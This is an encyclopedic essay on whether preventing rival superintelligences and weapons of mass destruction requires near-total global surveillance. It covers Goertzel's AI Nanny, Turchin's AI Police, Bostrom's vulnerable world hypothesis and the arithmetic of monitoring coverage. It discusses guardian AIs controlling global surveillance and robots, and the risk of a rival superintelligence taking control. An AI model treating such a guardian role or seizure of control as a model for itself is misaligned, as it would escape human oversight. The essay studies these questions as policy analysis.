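# Global surveillance as a condition for preventing rival superintelligences and weapons of mass destruction

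## The argument that prevention requires watching everything

Existential risks are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Discussions of global surveillance as a safeguard against them focus mostly on two dangers. One is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, built by someone who doesn't know how to control it. The other is a weapon of mass destruction, usually nuclear or biological, in the hands of people willing to use it. Some writers on both dangers argue that ruling out such a catastrophe requires detecting every attempt before it succeeds, which may mean watching nearly all of the world's computing, laboratories and communications.

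A similar idea appeared earlier in nuclear policy. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear energy under international control, and today the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Both deal with rare materials and large plants. The newer proposals would monitor much more because they concern technologies that might need neither.

### What a guardian is

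A guardian is an AI or institution with the limited task of preventing catastrophe and enough power to do it worldwide. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early and fairly detailed example, the AI Nanny, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) as a way to gain time. He expected technology to keep accelerating towards a Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, and he thought nobody yet knew how to make that turn out well.

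The AI Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have a link to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would control a very large number of robots and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its designers would give it explicit goals, among them a strong inhibition against changing those goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, and an instruction to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Another goal would be to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. That covers a rival superintelligence, meaning a second AI far more capable than humans that arises outside the guardian's control. (The Nanny would also have to help abolish disease and scarcity, so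 its mandate is wider than a guardian strictly needs.)

The surveillance network supplies information, the AI judges which activity is dangerous, and the robots intervene. Goertzel says little about the network itself. He answers the objection that worldwide surveillance is too hard to build by saying that the technology is already advancing fast for ordinary reasons, and he cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that before long everyone will be able to see what everyone else is doing. Another objection is that the Nanny might fail to recognise a technology cleverer than itself. In reply, he compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), again describes a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers,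 but also considers a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity for ever.

The futurist Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that such an AI would itself be a superintelligence and hard to control. He proposes using narrow AI instead, which is strong at particular tasks and relies more on large amounts of data and other resources than on general reasoning. This would create "a global surveillance state powered by a Narrow AI", or AI Police. He imagines that an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China, would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all other states, then use that advantage to install monitoring everywhere. The AI Police would identify every researcher and company able to build a forbidden AI, place instruments in every research centre capable of such work, and look for early signs of danger. It would also monitor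 nuclear weapons and biological risks.

Turchin says intelligence agencies already do all of this, but the new system would have no blind spots. He does not explain how to prevent a blind spot at the system's own centre. He does not recommend the plan, which amounts to starting a war against the rest of the world, and would much prefer that countries form a United Nations committee on global risks. But he thinks that committee would also need the AI Police to monitor dangerous research, so the surveillance would be needed even without the conquest.

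Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, put the designs on a scale of four levels. The lowest is a distributed surveillance system with just enough intelligence to enforce a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI that a large international project would build from extensive data, perhaps to serve as the brain of that surveillance system. The third is a network of narrow AIs that work as police, and the highest is Goertzel's Nanny. The levels differ greatly in intelligence, but all include some means of detecting forbidden projects.

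A guardian this powerful would be, or nearly be, a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency need not run daily life. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable.

### Four kinds of monitoring

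Monitoring can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much of ordinary life they touch.

Surveillance of people follows individuals, whatever they are doing. Turchin gives the example of New Orleans, where software from the data-analysis company Palantir used activity on social networks to identify potential criminals for closer monitoring.

Site inspection means sending people or instruments to particular places. For example, IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

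In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that biotechnology could use better ways to track where key materials and equipment are and who has them.

Verification means checking that a party keeps a stated commitment, without watching everything it does. For example, two states can verify an arms-reduction treaty by each checking that the other has destroyed the agreed number of weapons. Neither needs to know what the other's citizens read or buy.

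These four methods overlap in practice. Inspectors often visit a site to verify a treaty, and a guardian could use all four at once. But surveillance of people, if extensive enough, reaches everyone, while most people will never meet a nuclear inspector. The strong form of the argument is that prevention requires surveillance of people on that scale, together with close observation of what they do on computers and in laboratories.

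### The six premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some technology lets a small group, or one rival project, cause an irreversible catastrophe.
2. A guardian must stop virtually every attempt.
3. To stop an attempt, the guardian must detect it in time.
4. Attempts look like ordinary activity until late, so timely detection needs near-total monitoring.
5. No other means will do.
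6. The harms of such monitoring are smaller than the catastrophe it averts.

If all six premises hold, the guardian has to watch nearly everything, and letting it do so is right. No single author states the argument in quite this form. Bostrom gives hedged reasons for something like the first five premises but declines to assert the sixth. Goertzel and Turchin apply similar reasoning to AI. The rest of this section gives the reasons that defenders offer for the premises, and the following sections test them in order.

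Bostrom supports premise 1 with the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Goertzel argues that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less money, education and intelligence. He asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they joined forces with terrorists, now and in a couple of decades. In Turchin's version, the dangerous act is creating a self-improving AI, and no existing authority can monitor all the laboratories and individuals who might attempt it.

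Premise 2 follows from the word "irreversible". States try to prevent murder, but murders still happen and society carries on. Bostrom makes a similar point about greenhouse gases, which take time to build up to dangerous levels, so authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards and can miss a few. But if a single use of a weapon could kill billions, coverage would have to be very close to 100 per cent everywhere, which is why the guardian's reach is global. Coverage here means the share of dangerous attempts that monitoring detects early enough to stop. Bostrom writes that with a biological weapon of this sort, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent misuse, including a state that refused on grounds of privacy or personal freedom.

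Goertzel's replies to his critics suggest another reason why preventing rival superintelligences would require watching everything. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI will seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI that competes with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences and created one. A single missed project could therefore let a dangerous AI into the world and remove the condition on which he relies for the Nanny's own good behaviour.

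Premise 3 introduces preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a destructive act before anyone carries it out. Bostrom would want states to be able to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether they can do so depends, he says, on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether a watcher can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. The surveillance system also has to exist before the threat does, because a sophisticated one takes years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale, which would leave days or even hours to respond.

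Premise 4 moves from catching attempts to watching everyone by supposing that preparations for a catastrophe look ordinary at first. If they looked unusual from the start, a guardian could closely watch only the unusual cases. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people handle such things every day, and nothing about a purchase would distinguish the rare buyer who plans to make a bomb. The guardian therefore cannot choose suspects in advance, and must observe everyone closely enough to catch the moment when an ordinary activity becomes dangerous. This is why Bostrom pictures a society in which everybody wears a monitored camera and microphone. He says only that ubiquitous real-time surveillance "may" be necessary against threats of this type, and he thinks it is required for a general capacity to deal with any such invention,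 including those nobody has foreseen.

Premise 5 concerns the alternatives, most of which Bostrom considers himself. Censors can suppress a dangerous idea, but somebody else may rediscover it. Restricting materials works only if they are scarce. Deterrence does not work on the "apocalyptic residual", his name for the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Caution at one laboratory does not make other laboratories careful. A general halt to technology would require nearly ending invention everywhere, which he considers an existential catastrophe in itself. Goertzel also objects to a halt, because China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He considers a more hopeful alternative, a superintelligence that reliably respects human values, but judges it well beyond the science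 of 2011 or the near future. Turchin assumes that nobody can build one.

Premise 5 does not mean that surveillance is sufficient. When states themselves have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, Bostrom argues, perfect control over their own citizens would not help, and only effective global governance could restrain them. A guardian with worldwide power would provide both surveillance and global governance.

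Premise 6 is a value judgement, while the others are claims about how the world works. A reader can therefore accept the first five, conclude that only near-total monitoring would prevent the catastrophe, and still refuse the monitoring. Bostrom leaves the overall balance open. He does suggest that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. He also says that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Judging premise 6 therefore means weighing a burden that people would bear every day against a catastrophe that might never have come. Goertzel agrees that the AI Nanny is odious, but he says the same of government, which he thinks people need. He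 invites his critics to show him an alternative that is less odious and still moderately realistic.

### Weaker versions

Weaker versions of the argument drop or soften premise 4. Many dangerous projects do not look ordinary for long. They may leave a large footprint (observable traces such as equipment, electricity use, purchases and staff) or depend on a chokepoint (an essential input that few suppliers or sites control). A guardian could then monitor these footprints and chokepoints, mostly replacing the strong version's surveillance of people with inspection, tracking and verification.

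For biology, Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that not just anybody can buy a synthesis machine, and that certain kinds of laboratory monitor their staff and check their backgrounds. For AI, Turchin and colleagues list scarce inputs that an authority could restrict. The scarcest are the plants that make computer chips, of which they counted around 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. They are not sure that closing the plants would be enough, since the computers needed for a dangerous AI may already exist. They also consider a United Nations agency for AI modeled on the IAEA, and conclude that it would need much tighter and swifter control than the IAEA has, so much that it would in effect be a world government whose only purpose was containing AI.

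Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with limited measures where the danger seems greatest. He adds that these measures protect against only some possible scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

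## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Premise 1 is that some technology lets a small group, or one rival project, cause an irreversible catastrophe. Bostrom's 2019 paper gives the fullest defence of a similar claim. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not to especially careful or wise technology policy. Because people cannot un-invent things, the present strategy amounts to hoping that the urn contains no black ball.

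### The hypothesis and its terms

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Technology here includes scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines.

Bostrom calls today's world order the semi-anarchic default condition and describes it by three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially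 where vital security interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Both are far worse than anything in modern history. A death toll of 15 per cent would be more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War, as a share of world population. By the estimates Bostrom cites, the Great Depression reduced world output by at most about 15 per cent, and the world soon recovered most of the loss.

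Bostrom deliberately sets this bar below human extinction. He wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing and global governance, and he thinks something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust would be enough. But this leaves a gap between his hypothesis and premise 1, because civilisation might lose 15 per cent of its people and recover. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever caused an irreversible catastrophe. He mentions a stricter version, limited to extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but most of the paper uses the lower bar.

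### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which is the basis of both reactors and bombs. It later turned out that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

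Szilard would have faced a dilemma. Other physicists are bound to have the same idea sooner or later, so he has to persuade them to stop publishing. If he doesn't explain why, few of them will listen. If he does explain, he spreads the dangerous knowledge himself. (The general name for a risk that arises from spreading true information is an information hazard.)

Suppose he then wins over Albert Einstein, and the two of them alert President Roosevelt, as they did in real life. The government could ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, but it couldn't explain the ban without giving the secret away. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the students and staff who lost their places would wonder what the secret was. Some would work it out, and some of those would talk. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could instead try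 to remove the ingredients. Metal is too basic to civilisation to ban, but the government could ban glass production and seize batteries. Some people would hide their batteries first, and pieces of old glass would remain for a long time.

In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. The survivors leave the towns and give up glass and electricity. The authorities punish possession of forbidden materials harshly, for example by execution on the spot, and rely on paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what is left. Even then the knowledge survives, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

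The story shows that nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physical facts that nobody chose or knew in advance. Szilard's contemporaries could just as well have found that they were easy to make. The story is not evidence that such an easily made weapon exists.

### Four types of vulnerability

The easy nukes story illustrates a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count if the same effort let the team release a disease that killed billions, because a single success would be enough.

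In the easy nukes story, hundreds of people acting separately each destroy a city, so no single person has to destroy the world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people at today's population.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, submarines helped give both superpowers a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unscathed. Each side would then have had reason to attack simply because it feared the other would.

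In a Type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

In a Type 0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is that somebody accidentally devastates civilisation. The example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Analysis indicates that the chance is negligible, but analysis can have hidden flaws. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two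 lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction.

### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom stresses that a vulnerable world is not doomed. In principle, people could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, or establish extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives hold only limited promise.

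Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous, but he favours restraint in particular areas. For example, laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, could make weapons material easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth that risk. More broadly, he argues for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protections arrive before the dangers or soon after them. This can give the world more time, but the world stays vulnerable if protection remains much harder than destruction however far technology advances.

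Changing motives does little against a Type 1 vulnerability, where one willing person may be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could then lie anywhere within about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers reduces it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), or roughly 8 per cent of that range.

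Motives matter more when few people have access to the technology. If only specialists in one kind of laboratory could use a new biological technique for its first few years, screening applicants more closely might keep destructive people away from it during that time. In a Type 2a case the actors may be two or three states, and a first-strike advantage would be much less alarming if those states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks changing the states' attitudes would be difficult, though easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. For Type 2b he suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt at least half the population into the harmful act, and that even doubling people's altruism would help only in a narrow range of cases.

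That leaves policing and governance, and how useful each one is depends on the type.

| Type | Does watching individuals help? | Does global governance help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy nukes) | Yes, and it may be necessary | Yes, where a state refuses to police its own territory |
| 2a (safe first strike) | Unclear, and it may do harm | Yes, it is the main remedy |
| 2b (worse global warming) | Mainly where the harmful acts are hard to observe | Yes, to make every state do its part |
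| 0 (surprising strangelets) | Little, because nobody intends harm | Little by itself, because well-coordinated actors would still go ahead |

The entries for Type 0 follow from Bostrom's definition of it, and he doesn't argue for them at length. For Type 2a, he argues that better surveillance might help states verify arms treaties. But he finds it equally plausible that stronger control at home would on balance make this type of vulnerability worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the ability of modern governments to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower would also do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

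### Where a rival superintelligence belongs

The biological danger fits Type 1 best among those a guardian would exist to prevent. Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field where a discovery could suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. Actual nuclear weapons belong mostly to states. Nine states had them when he wrote, and there was no reason to believe that any other group ever had.

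Bostrom deals with superintelligence in a note to his discussion of the first atomic test, where he treats a race to build one as a possible real-world Type 2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. The atomic example starts from the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, but Bostrom supposes that they had left a 1 per cent chance, which only another ten years of study could settle. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have taken the risk anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait.

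In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) similarly describes superintelligence as a collective action problem. Everyone who can help build it has an incentive to do so, even if the result is an enormous risk for all.

On this view, the risk of a rival superintelligence is a weak reason for watching individuals, because the actors who matter are governments and the companies that can afford to build one. A guardian would need to know what they are doing in their data centres and whether they are keeping their agreements. It would learn very little about that from cameras on everyone else.

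If superintelligence became cheap enough for any small group to build and use for mass destruction, it would be a Type 1 vulnerability on Bostrom's definition, though he does not discuss this case. It might even be worse than easy nukes, because the danger would come from people who wrongly believed they could control their AI as well as from people who wanted destruction. Bostrom notes elsewhere that when many people can each take a step on their own, somebody is likely to take it even if it is very unwise, since only one of them has to misjudge. Nielsen expects that small, unfunded and perhaps anonymous groups will run AI projects in future and do substantial harm, although he is writing there about AI in general. So the case for watching individuals to prevent a rival superintelligence rests on a forecast that building one will become cheap.

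### Is premise 1 true?

The hypothesis cannot be tested in the usual way because, as Nielsen points out, it concerns all possible future technologies, and even a cheap invention that wiped out humanity would not show that such an end had been near-inevitable. He proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen implicitly held something like this view for most of his life. He now thinks that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it, and that the disagreement is about whether "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily followed recipes for catastrophe, are possible.

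Nielsen gives two reasons for not relying on common sense here. The first is that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The second is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated with inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could light the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and free more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, any of them could start it. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, and nothing suggests that Earth is like this. The example shows only that a civilisation can be vulnerable to a catastrophe even if nothing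 like it has happened before.

No invention so far has been a black ball, which makes a high risk per invention hard to believe. Suppose people have made N inventions, each with the same independent probability p of being a black ball. The chance that none was is (1 − p)^N, which falls below one half once p is greater than about 0.69/N. But if p were as high as 0.69/N, the next N inventions would again have only an even chance of all being safe, and at a growing rate of invention they would arrive faster than the last N did.

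That calculation treats inventions as random draws. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, writing that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. He argues that engineers reach new technologies through steps they can explain, usually starting from established or neighbouring ones. Researchers should therefore be able to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and find the dangerous ones in advance. Society could then leave the black balls in the urn instead of waiting for them to appear and policing everybody afterwards. He compares the problem to a broken-down car. An owner who knows nothing about cars might consider replacing every part or having the manufacturer monitor them all, but a good mechanic has a mental map of the parts and finds the fault.

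Bostrom partly anticipates this. He says the urn metaphor has limits and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. One weakness of the comparison with a mechanic is that mechanics have seen many broken cars, but nobody has seen a black ball. A map good enough to locate one would show its readers where to look, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma. Someone would also still have to keep every state and laboratory away from the marked area. Mapping could help settle whether premise 1 is true, but if it is, policing and governance would still be needed. Ćirković describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it.

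Other critics doubt that enough people would use a black ball. Most terrorists want something short of the end of civilisation, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. The people who want destruction for its own sake are far fewer, and probably less competent and less well connected. Bostrom answers that in a Type 1 case a few are enough. He mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would, he thinks, probably have used them. The objection is weak if anyone could make the weapon at the kitchen sink, but stronger if making it takes a team a year, since very few people may be both willing and able to do that.

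Ćirković adds that the number of such people is not fixed. He proposes a "Ye Wenjie effect", named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so more surveillance and global policing, if they crept towards totalitarianism, could increase the number of people they are meant to stop. He supports this with the novel and with scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but gives no figures. The conjecture is plausible, and if it is right, the remedy makes premise 1 more likely to hold.

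Another weak point is the clause "if technological development continues". Development might stall, or governments might steer it away from the most dangerous areas. The hypothesis could still be true, since it only describes what happens if development continues, but premise 1 would be false because nobody would ever have the technology. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that a general halt won't happen. Selective restraint is more realistic, and he supports it, so a defender of premise 1 has to assume that such restraint will fail at least once with a technology dangerous enough to matter.

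Some optimists argue that faster progress would make the world safer. Progress also produces vaccines, protective equipment and the wealth to pay for them, they say, and faster progress shortens the time between a danger and its remedy. Bostrom agrees that vulnerabilities can close. In his easy nukes story, the vulnerability would end if an invention made it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Nielsen observes that fire is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-retardant materials and firefighters. But a vaccine can exist long before most people have received it, and an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place. So even if a weapon and its remedy were invented at the same time, the weapon could be used before the remedy was widely available.

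Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Several of these criticisms treat him as an advocate of worldwide surveillance, which is an easy reading of his paper's summary. According to the summary, a general capacity to deal with black balls that give individuals the means of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This describes what full protection would take, and he does not judge whether that protection is worth having. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Neither he nor Nielsen nor Ćirković estimates the hypothesis's probability.

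## How complete monitoring would have to be

If premise 1 is true, premises 2 and 3 imply that a guardian must detect virtually every attempt in time. Simple arithmetic shows what detection rate this requires and how much that rate depends on who can make an attempt.

### Counting missed attempts

The number of attempts that a guardian should expect to miss is:

expected missed attempts = people able to act × share willing × (1 − coverage)

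In the easy nukes story anyone can make the weapon. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people would use it, the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible for the apocalyptic residual, there would be 8,000 would-be attackers. Coverage of 99.9 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for any police force, but it would still miss about 8 of them. If each attacker's chance of getting through is independent of the others', the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 3,000. To reduce the chance that anyone gets through to roughly 1 per cent, the guardian would need coverage of about 99.9999 per cent.

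Both inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how many people would destroy a city or a civilisation if they could. The formula also assumes that every willing person tries once and that every attempt that monitoring misses succeeds. If only one in ten of those missed attempts succeeded, coverage of 99.999 per cent would be enough.

Coverage is the share of attempts, rather than of people, that the guardian watches, so a guardian with good leads might catch nearly every attacker while watching very few people. But if attackers look like everyone else until the last moment, as premise 4 supposes, the guardian can't catch anyone it isn't watching. In the easy nukes case, it could then leave no more than about 10,000 people unwatched worldwide. It would also have to recognise nearly every attempt among the people it watched and reach nearly all of those attackers in time. If it succeeded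 99.99 per cent of the time at each of watching, recognising and reaching attackers, it would still fail to stop two or three.

A country of 8 million people that stayed outside the system would contain about 8 would-be attackers, and more if others moved there. Bostrom mentions a similar problem with today's controls on dangerous microbes, where the lack of global coordination lets bad actors shop around for laxer rules.

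### When few people are able to act

If the weapon takes specialist skill that only 10,000 people have, the expected number of would-be attackers at a rate of one in a million is 0.01. The guardian would then meet the same target with no monitoring.

The real number of capable people is uncertain even for biology, where several writers have tried to estimate it. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) started with the more than two million people who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had some training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in twenty of those were skilled enough to assemble a virus from a published protocol, which leaves over 5,000 people. *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, estimates that at least 30,000 people can assemble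 an influenza virus from scratch.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) estimated how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He treats them as a pool of competent people, and says that far fewer engineer organisms.

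None of these figures is a count of people who could cause a catastrophe today. According to the same Asterisk interview, nobody yet knows of a virus that would start a new pandemic if someone released it. The worry is that researchers will identify one and publish it. Esvelt writes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that, on current trends, tens of thousands of skilled people will within a decade have access to the information they would need to cause a pandemic single-handedly.

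The pool could also grow well beyond specialists. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a sceptical series, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes fellow philosopher Toby Ord as saying that cheaper and easier biotechnology could make the pool thousands or millions of times larger. A thousandfold increase on 10,000 is 10 million. The table gives the coverage needed to keep expected misses to about 0.01 for pools of different sizes, under two guesses at the share willing.

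| People able to act | Attackers if 1 in a million is willing | Coverage needed (per cent) | Attackers if 1 in 10,000 is willing | Coverage needed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.9999 | 800,000 | 99.999999 |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.9 | 1,000 | 99.999 |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 94 | 18 | 99.94 |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 67 | 3 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The share of capable people who are willing to cause mass destruction matters as much as their number, and there is no good reason to think specialists are as likely to be willing as everyone else. Long training and a career to lose may discourage them, but someone who wants mass destruction may acquire the skills for that purpose. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with Esvelt on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that he thinks people who want to destroy all human life are more common than most of us suppose.

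An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) splits the population into groups, each with its own probability of ending civilisation. Suppose that each of 10,000 ordinary specialists has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to attempt an attack, and that ten members of a cult have trained for one and intend to carry it out. The specialists add 0.01 to the expected number of attempts and the cult adds 10. A guardian would gain far more by finding the cult than by watching the specialists.

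Artificial intelligence could move the world up the table by giving novices some of the specialists' skill, but it is unclear whether it is doing so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is even harder.

### One failure or many

The target of 0.01 makes sense only for single-failure harms, where one successful attempt would cause an irreparable catastrophe. Examples are a self-spreading pathogen that kills billions and a rival superintelligence that takes control, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Bostrom thinks that if a team of five could make such a pathogen in a year, it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

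Civilisation could survive the loss of some cities, so its survival would not depend on near-perfect monitoring. If devastating it would take 300 destroyed cities, and there were 8,000 attackers each able to destroy one, coverage of 97 per cent would keep the expected number of losses to 240. No government would accept that many, and a guardian would aim for much higher coverage. Because the harm requires many failures, the authorities could also study the first attack and tighten controls before later ones. But attackers would learn too. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would be familiar everywhere, so the share of people willing to attempt one might rise as the controls improved.

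Some harms fall between the two. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance every year of releasing a germ that kills half of humanity. Extinction takes 8,000 years on average, but only because releases become rare once nearly everyone has died. The model's population grows at 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years, so it can hold steady only when releases come about 35 years apart. At those odds, that means a world of roughly 300,000 people.

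Preventing a single-failure harm does not always require watching many people. Sotos counts only about two people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Or suppose that twenty governments and companies could build a rival superintelligence, and that half of them would try. Keeping expected misses below 0.01 across those ten attempts would again require coverage above 99.9 per cent. But the guardian would have only twenty organisations to watch, and it could watch them very closely without knowing anything about the rest of the population. A need for near-perfect coverage therefore does not by itself determine how much of ordinary life a guardian must see.

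### Risk over a century

A guardian has to succeed every year. If the yearly chance of failure is a constant r, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − r)^t. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 90 per cent chance of a century without failure, while a risk of 1 per cent gives about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of a safe century, the yearly risk has to be about 0.01 per cent. Goertzel's AI Nanny could stay in charge for up to 200 years, and with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent it would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long without failure.

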